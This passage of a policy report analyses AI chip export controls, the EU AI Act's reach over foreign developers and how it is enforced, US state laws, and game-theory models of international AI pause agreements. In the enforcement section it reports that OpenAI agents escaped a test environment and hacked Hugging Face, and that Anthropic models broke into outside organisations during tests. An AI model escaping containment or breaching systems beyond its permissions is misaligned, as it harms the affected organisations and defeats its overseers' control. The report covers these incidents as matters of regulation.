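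American chipmakers warned that restricted countries would turn to China. CSIS doubted that they could buy much Chinese hardware soon, since Huawei was one or two generations behind and China would probably keep most of its limited output for itself. It was more concerned that they would turn to Chinese models. A country that is short of chips can't train a leading model, but its engineers can download an open-weight one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and learn to build on it with little computing power. The rule's separate control on model weights also exempted published weights, which gave developers another reason to publish. But CSIS thought a cloud provider might refuse a training job because it couldn't know beforehand whether the customer would publish the model.

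CSIS also thought that some middle-tier countries might develop modest chips of their own, so as to depend on neither Washington nor Beijing.

### How the rule ended

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) lists the agency's reasons, including the burden on industry and the tension with countries given "second-tier" status. Older controls stayed in force, and by Legal 500's count, exporters still needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about forty countries.

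The Commerce Department then struggled to write a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft from February 2026 that tied scrutiny to the size of a project. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to accept inspections by American officials. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have needed assurances between governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March.

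BIS finally removed the tiers from its regulations in its rule on remote access, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026. The rule also added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where most buyers need a licence.

Carnegie warned in May 2025 that smugglers would move from country to country, and that officials tired of chasing them might return to something like the tiers. The November rule is a partial return to them, though it has no national caps. It also favours American cloud companies again by exempting buyers headquartered in the United States, whose suppliers must file monthly reports instead, according to the National Law Review.

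The administration seems to have been divided over this change. WilmerHale notes that BIS, in its announcement, described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### Data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf states have the energy and money that large data centres need. CSIS reported in early 2025 that the Emirati AI company G42 and its data-centre business, Khazna, were planning 5,000 megawatts of capacity across the Middle East. The United States and the UAE signed an agreement on AI that May.

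In return, the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports similar terms in the licences that allowed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, to supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The two countries had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure at home.

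BIS loosened the rules for the UAE further in July 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies can receive advanced chips without a licence, though state-owned companies cannot. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), eight American companies can do the same, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. So can G42 and its affiliate Core42, but only until 6 April 2027, by which time they must become American companies or apply for approval. Everyone who uses the chips must be on the approved list. BIS's other controls on users and uses still apply, including, since November, the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

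The Gulf agreements fit the argument that sales create leverage, but the United States obtained these terms because it had a licence requirement to waive. It may not have asked for the right ones. Matching investment brings money to the United States but does nothing to keep chips or computing power away from Chinese companies. Carnegie had urged Washington to make the Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. For security, BIS relies partly on Emirati enforcement and on an export control officer stationed in the United Arab Emirates, which it describes as a global logistics hub.

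### Terms for selling the H200 to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and BIS set the terms in January 2026. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and has more and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify for this review, the seller must meet several conditions:

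- The processing power it ships to China and Macau in chips of that model may not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the model's launch.
- It must certify that the exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, on American soil.
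- The buyer must screen its customers to keep out military users and other prohibited parties, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

These Taiwanese-made chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, which exposes them to a 25% American tariff.

If the buyer rents out the chips, its customers need BIS's permission to share model weights trained on those chips with anyone not named in the application. Read literally, this rule would stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s without that permission.

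The new policy applies only to chips going from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still presume they will deny a licence when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre abroad. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 in Beijing than in Johor, Malaysia, although American officials could probably check on the chip more easily in Johor.

### Whether Chinese orders displace American ones

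The Institute for Progress, which had opposed sales of the H20, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the 50% cap allows between 787,000 and one million H200s. A million would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could supply in 2026. A million is also twenty times the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given India or Poland.

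IFP's main objection is that making new H200s for China would leave American customers with fewer chips. The H200 and the B200 use the same type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with six stacks in an H200 and eight in a B200, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. At 15,800 TPP per H200 and 36,000 per B200, China would gain about 1.6 billion TPP of computing power, while American customers would lose 2.7 billion, about 1.7 times as much.

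This calculation assumes that memory makers can't increase their output. IFP cites statements from all three major suppliers that their HBM for 2026 has sold out. It also notes that Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to its newer Vera Rubin chips in March 2026, which suggests that the two compete for the same resources.

The objection is much weaker for chips Nvidia had already made, as IFP acknowledges. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and its combined sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Supporters of the sales can reply that exporting chips American customers don't want deprives nobody, and that the certification requirement is meant to block exports that would. IFP thinks some American customers might still want the old chips at the price offered to Chinese buyers.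 That price was about $27,000 each, compared with $30,000 or more online. Only BIS can demand the private sales data that would settle this.

The shortage also weakens the claim that Chinese sales pay for American research. A million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, but if Nvidia can sell everything it makes to American customers, that income would mostly replace American sales. The claim is stronger for unsold stock, or when chips are plentiful.

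### What the argument predicts

The argument for selling chips to China includes two testable predictions. One is that Chinese companies will buy the chips Washington permits. They had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, but Beijing also has to allow the imports.

The other prediction is that these purchases will slow the development of Chinese substitutes. If so, Huawei should sell fewer chips than it otherwise would, or Chinese developers should put less work into Huawei's software. Huawei could still grow if the prediction is right, because it might have grown even faster without American competition. But if Huawei grew just as quickly when Nvidia could sell to China as when it couldn't, that would suggest American chips were adding to China's supply rather than replacing Chinese ones.

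IFP's figures give some reason to expect this result in the short run. If Chinese factories can meet only a small part of demand, Huawei can probably sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Sales of the H200 could still hold Huawei back by keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA, but that would take longer.

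## Governing foreign developers through access to the domestic market

Both sides of the chip debate look for leverage in US exports, but a government can also gain leverage over foreign companies that want to sell in its own market. If that market is large and rich enough, few developers will give it up, so the government can set conditions on sales there and expect a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou to meet them.

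The European Union has the most reason to use market access to govern foreign developers. It has more than 400 million fairly prosperous inhabitants, but AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes it as a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. Its main instrument is the AI Act, which became law in 2024. *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (Almada, 2025) explains that the EU modelled the Act on its product-safety laws, which set conditions a product must meet before anyone may sell it in the single market.

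### Two routes into the AI Act

Article 2 determines which companies the Act covers. The Act distinguishes between a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of tasks, and an AI system, which is the product that people use. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose models, and ChatGPT is a system.

The EU AI Act reaches foreign developers mainly through the EU market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, it applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the provider is based. Companies that charge nothing for their models also count as providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* help developers determine whether the Act covers them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) lists some of the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market, which include offering it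 through a programming interface, uploading it to a repository and building it into a product.

A developer can come under the Act without dealing with Europe directly. For example, an American company might supply its model to a Canadian company that builds an app and sells it in France. Freshfields explains that under the guidelines, the American company generally counts as the model's provider. If the American company has clearly ruled out use in the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

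The Act's other route covers companies outside the EU that supply or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. It therefore applies to a recruitment firm in Bangalore that uses AI to rank applicants for a bank in Frankfurt, even if the software never leaves India. Without this route, European companies could avoid the rules by hiring contractors abroad. The Act's preamble describes this scenario, according to William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*.

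It is unclear how far the output route extends. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 requires only that the output be used there. Suppose a consultant in Ohio uses an AI system to write a report for a client in Chicago, who forwards it to an office in Berlin. Article 2 seems to cover the consultant, but the preamble suggests it shouldn't. EU courts use preambles to interpret unclear provisions, not to override clear ones, so the consultant can't be sure whether the Act applies.

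The output route, however, applies only to AI systems. A company that trains a general-purpose model and never markets it in Europe doesn't take on a model provider's duties just because Europeans read the model's output. Whether a developer of an advanced model has those duties depends almost entirely on whether it puts the model on the European market.

### What model providers must do

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must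 test these models before and after release and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would cross that threshold in about 29 days.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before marketing a model. Article 54, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the regulator's requests. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the regulator why. Developers of open-weight models need a representative only if the model poses systemic risk.

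According to Friedl (2025), a developer that fails to appoint a representative risks a ban on its model, and representatives may face fines too. The threat of fines gives representatives a reason to choose their clients carefully. But a representative mainly gives the regulator an address in Europe, and may be a small specialist firm that holds none of the developer's assets.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it by July 2026, but Meta had not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

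### Powers and fines

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as escalating steps. The office can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model with access to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

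The Commission can also fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine of up to 30% of its turnover.

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment didn't change either of the ways a developer can come under the Act or postpone the duties of model providers.

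The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office. It now supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and it can inspect premises and impose recurring penalties, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

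The AI Office has few of the skilled staff needed to use these powers. The Next Web reported that the unit handling advanced models had 36 people in July, and AP reported that the office was hiring 38 more. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030, according to Christoph.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers against foreign model developers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some of the requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

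That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked for further details, including where the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

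The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May.

The Commission has gone further under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, by opening a formal investigation of X in January 2026. The investigation concerns X's AI tool Grok and began after sexually explicit images that users had made by manipulating photographs appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

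### Training and internal use

The AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face incident, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny. A Commission official replied that the office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

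International law would probably let the EU regulate a hack that harms European customers, because the hack has effects in Europe. The AI Act, however, depends on a system's connection to the market, not on its effects. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The Act's exclusion for pre-market testing doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, which hardly describes an accidental break-in.

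The Commission has a better argument if the model later goes on sale. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this reading, a developer that wants to sell a model in Europe is also responsible for its conduct before the model goes on sale.

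The EU can regulate training abroad indirectly, by making compliance with its rules a condition of sale. The copyright rules work similarly. According to William Fry, providers are expected under the preamble to respect EU copyright law wherever they train their models.

If a developer never sells a model, the EU has no sale to attach conditions to and no product to withdraw. The EU AI Act would impose no duties on a company in Texas for a model it trained and used only to write its own code or help design its next model. A market rule can therefore miss a developer's most capable model during the months when only its own staff use it, even though a model can escape or cause harm before release.

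### The Brussels effect

Supporters of market-access rules hope that companies will follow them even where they don't have to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In its de facto form, a company follows the EU's rules everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. The de jure form often comes later, when companies that already follow the stricter rules lobby other governments to impose them on everyone else.

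Bradford's 2020 book gives five conditions for this. The market must be large, its regulators must be capable, and its rules must be strict. The rules must also target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical or too expensive to make different versions for different markets.

Almada thinks the AI Act meets these conditions less well than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that became a model for laws around the world. Outside the high-risk category, the Act's rules aren't especially strict, so a company that follows them may still have to do more to comply with Brazilian or South Korean law. Companies may also find it practical to make a separate European version of some types of AI.

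Other governments may also find the Act hard to copy. It relies on European standards bodies and product-safety regulators, whose equivalents they may lack, and it contains compromises made for European politics. They also have alternatives, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which puts more emphasis on individual rights. Almada still expects the Act to be influential, and thought in early 2025 that it was too soon to judge. The Omnibus has since postponed the Act's strictest rules, which strengthens the case for doubting its influence.

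The argument is weaker for advanced models. A developer can easily add a label or a filter for European users alone, but training one leading model for Europe and another for everyone else would be extremely expensive. Rules about training data or safety testing are therefore likely to affect all of a model's customers. The duties of model providers, which the AI Office has started to enforce, should produce a stronger Brussels effect than most of the Act, unless developers keep a model out of Europe.

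*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a more cooperative view, in which the Act is one of several approaches and regulators adapt to one another.

### American objections

The law firm Mayer Brown objects in *Legal Grounds for Challenging the Overreach of European Regulations on US-Based Companies* (2025) that the EU claims authority over companies whose only connection to Europe may be that Europeans can use their products. In the firm's example, a Texas company that sells a résumé-screening tool to a single French employer may have to assess the tool's conformity with EU rules, keep technical documentation, monitor the tool after the sale and arrange human oversight. Mayer Brown argues that the cost of compliance may lead American start-ups to abandon plans to expand into Europe.

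Supporters of the rules reply that data and AI output cross borders, so rules that stopped at the border wouldn't protect anyone. A simpler reply in the résumé example is that the Texas company chose to sell in France, and regulating sales on a state's own territory is the least controversial use of jurisdiction. The objection is stronger against the output route, because a company may not know where its customers will use the output it gives them.

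The United States is also badly placed to object in principle, given its own claims over Dutch chip-making machines.

A company that wants to challenge the Act can reach the EU's Court of Justice in several ways. Mayer Brown suggests contesting a national regulator's decision and asking the national court to refer the question. A company could also apply for an exemption and challenge the refusal. It is too late to challenge the Act directly, but a company can challenge a later measure that the Commission adopts under it and argue that the Act itself is invalid.

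An earlier case suggests the EU's Court of Justice would be sympathetic to the EU. American airlines objected when the EU charged them for carbon emissions over an entire flight to Europe, including the part outside European airspace. The court upheld the charge in 2011, partly because the airlines had chosen to use European airports. But China told its airlines not to take part, Congress authorised the US government to do the same, and in 2012 the EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents. Foreign governments can pressure the EU into not enforcing a lawful market rule, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over Europe's digital rules.

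### Collecting from three developers

Suppose the Commission fines three foreign developers and orders each to withdraw a model from the EU. One has offices and revenue in Europe, one only sells access online, and one has no European presence and publishes its weights.

| Developer | Fine | Seize | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has EU offices and revenue | Can collect through national courts | Bank accounts, property, money owed by customers | Sales and hosted access |
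| Only sells access online | Can impose, but hard to collect | Little beyond payments still in Europe | App-store listings, the website, use by European businesses |
| Publishes open weights, with no EU presence | Very unlikely to collect | Almost nothing | Some download pages, and European companies that host or build on the model |

A company with European offices will probably pay a fine imposed by the European Commission, because national courts in the EU must enforce the fine and the company's future European sales are likely to be worth more.

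An American company that only sells online can refuse to pay a foreign fine, since American courts traditionally don't enforce foreign penalties. One example is Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial-recognition searches and has no office in the EU. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total, including €30.5 million from the Dutch in 2024, but Clearview maintains that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. In response, the Dutch authority looked into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. A 2024 study by Czerniawski, as summarised by AI World, found that European regulators have persistently struggled to enforce the GDPR abroad and argued that the AI Act faces similar constraints.

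Regulators can block a foreign developer's service more easily than they can collect a fine from it. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Determined users can still get around such blocks with software that hides their location, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to rely on it.

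The Italian order did not affect DeepSeek's open weights, which regulators can restrict only through companies that host or build on them. The Commission took a similar approach on 2 December, when it asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about apps that make fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times. Pressure on such companies can keep a model out of most European businesses.

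### State laws and federal purchasing

American states also regulate developers through access to their markets. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and the cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

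The law doesn't limit these duties to companies based in California. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, is more explicit, covering models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Companies elsewhere could argue that the Constitution bars one state from regulating the whole country's AI industry. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court ruled that the law's effect on how farmers elsewhere worked was not enough reason to strike it down.

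Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 also requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California can enforce this because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there, which gives the state authority over their operations within its territory as well as their sales. Getting such a summary from a laboratory in Hangzhou would be much harder. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

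Governments can also set conditions as customers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They warned that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because the models are cheap and work well, and that removing them later would take years.

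A purchasing ban binds American contractors who want federal money, so it doesn't require any authority over a Chinese developer. That makes it one of the few measures that work against freely available weights from a developer with no American assets. The developer would lose users and influence more than revenue. But the ban wouldn't make the model safer, and companies without federal contracts could keep using it unless they ran sensitive infrastructure.

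The US Commerce Department could probably go further and ban a Chinese company from selling its hosted AI service in the United States. In June 2024 it used its power over technology from foreign adversaries to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software there.

### Withheld models and relocated companies

Critics of market rules warn that developers will stay away. There are several documented cases, mostly from Europe:

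- **ChatGPT in Italy.** OpenAI blocked Italian users in March 2023 after the data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data. It returned four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to opt out of training.
- **Google's Bard.** Google launched this chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. The Irish privacy regulator said it hadn't received enough information, and Bard arrived in July.
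- **Apple Intelligence.** Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back some AI features in the EU because of a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. It released most of them on European iPhones in April 2025.
- **Meta's Llama models.** The licence for Llama 3.2, from September 2024, denies companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use its image-reading versions. Meta had blamed unpredictable regulation, and it put a similar restriction on Llama 4 in 2025.

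The first three delays lasted between four weeks and about ten months, and the companies then returned to the market. OpenAI also changed its product for Italy, as supporters of market rules would predict. Meta's restriction is better evidence for the critics, since it lasted through another generation of models and kept European developers from building on them. All four disputes mainly concerned privacy or competition law, so they don't show how companies will respond to the AI Act's safety duties.

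Market rules give developers less reason to move, because a company that leaves Paris for Texas must still follow the AI Act if it sells its model in France. European technology companies were moving abroad before the Act existed. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion. Forty had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States, many of them to find investors.

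Rules that depend on a company's nationality or location give it more reason to relocate. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, after the US Treasury questioned an American investment in it. Meta agreed to buy the company that December. But the move did not end Beijing's oversight of the company, and in January 2026 China's commerce ministry began reviewing whether the sale complied with Chinese export and foreign investment rules.

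## The case for agreement between governments

People who favour agreement between governments point out that market rules don't cover a model that a company trains abroad and uses only for itself. They want Beijing to agree to limits on how companies in China build advanced models, because only Beijing can enforce them. A treaty could also give foreign inspectors the permission they need to enter Chinese data centres.

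The Chinese and American governments each have little reason to restrain their own AI companies if the other country's companies race ahead. The case for an agreement therefore depends on whether both would gain more from mutual restraint than from trying to get ahead, and whether each could tell if the other was cheating.

### The choice as a game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two states that each choose whether to pause or advance. In its example, each state values survival at 1 and control over the most powerful AI at 4. The states share control equally unless one advances alone and takes all of it. The risk of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

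If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A state that advances alone can expect 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The table shows all four outcomes, with State A's payoff first.

| | State B pauses | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| State A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The two states face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. State A does better by advancing whatever State B does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if State B does not advance, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if State B does. The same is true of State B, so both advance and each gets only 1.0.

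The result depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is too dangerous to be a prisoner's dilemma. If one state racing alone is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two, the 20% risk becomes 40%, and advancing alone is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. A state will then pause if it expects its rival to pause, but it will still advance if it expects its rival to advance.

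### When one state can pause alone

If the United States alone holds back, the most advanced development may move to China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

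In Gan's model, the leader can pause for longer. A follower that is six months behind takes twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it makes much of its progress by learning from the leader and has less left to learn as the gap closes. Gan took the twelve months as an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to find that about 80% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from the leader. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research, an American pause would have to be shorter.

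*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how a lead and a fear of accidents affect a state's choice between racing and pausing. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would be disastrous for both states. One version of the model assumes that the winner takes everything, neither state leads, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the model's formulas, each state will then pause alongside the other if it thinks losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It will pause while the other races only if it puts that ratio at about 8.9 or more.

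In this model, a large lead makes it much easier to pause alone. A leader that would win an even contest 95% of the time will pause whatever its rival does, because it would still win about four times in five if it paused alone. The follower will keep racing unless it considers losing control at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, because it would almost certainly lose if both paused.

### What a verified agreement changes

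Suppose the two states in Gan's example agree to pause and inspect each other's data centres. If inspectors catch one of them advancing, the other resumes and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If nobody notices in time, the cheat gets 3.2. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating yields 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, so a higher chance should deter a government that reasons this way. A chance only slightly higher may not reassure a nervous rival, because a government that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three.

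Inspectors also have less time to detect cheating as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that started cheating later would catch up faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Detecting the cheating in time therefore requires more inspection the longer the pause lasts, and after about 19 months the necessary inspections cost more than the agreement is worth. If inspections cost half as much, that point comes after about 32 months.

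Gan's simulations suggest that the main benefit of an agreement is that it allows a longer pause. If both countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. A one-year pause cuts it to 29% if only the leader pauses and to 27% if both do. But the leader can't pause alone for a second year without losing its lead, while a two-year pause by both cuts the risk to 7%. These figures come from a very pessimistic scenario, and they assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the most advanced stage. If the other country continues development afterwards, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

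### Proposals for international limits

Scher and colleagues propose some of the strictest limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and runs above 10²² would need its approval and monitoring. Members would also restrict research into better AI algorithms. These restrictions could last for decades.

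To check compliance, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have physical access to the chips. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level but only 18 days to reach the monitored one. Governments would also interview researchers.

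A country that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and could face sanctions. If it still tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a draft treaty article with commentary from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

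Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would allow much more development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would set a shared ceiling on what AI models can do and raise it at the same rate in both countries. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when models matched the most capable people, and use those models to work on safety.

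Under Plan A, the two governments would tell the few companies that make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They would also move existing chips to data centres that the other side could inspect, and by the plan's estimate they would find 98.5% of them. Each government would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Other countries could join as observers with little say, and would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. A country that refused would presumably struggle to buy chips.

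Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a less definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Companies in democratic countries would start by admitting outside evaluators and agreeing on limits. Their governments would then seek agreement with China at one of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Until then, Amodei would keep chip controls on China so that it doesn't overtake democratic countries during a slowdown.

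One of Amodei's levels is a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on the American and Soviet agreements that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Similarly, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The MIRI proposal and Plan A deal with this problem better because they put inspectors inside the data centres.

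### Chip controls as enforcement or pressure

Some supporters of an agreement want to use chip export controls to enforce it. Under the MIRI proposal, members would apply export controls mainly to countries outside the coalition, and a country could get chips by joining and accepting inspection. The United States does not currently offer China chips on those terms.

Others want to use the controls as pressure before an agreement exists. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would give Washington more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage risks. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. When the leader's chance of winning rises from 50% to 95%, the follower has to fear an accident more than twice as much before it will join a pause. But the model leaves out anything Washington could offer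 in return, such as access to chips.

Critics of export controls think the controls destroy the trust that an agreement needs. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of seeking to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This suspicion is easy to believe when the United States asks China to slow down while tightening chip controls.

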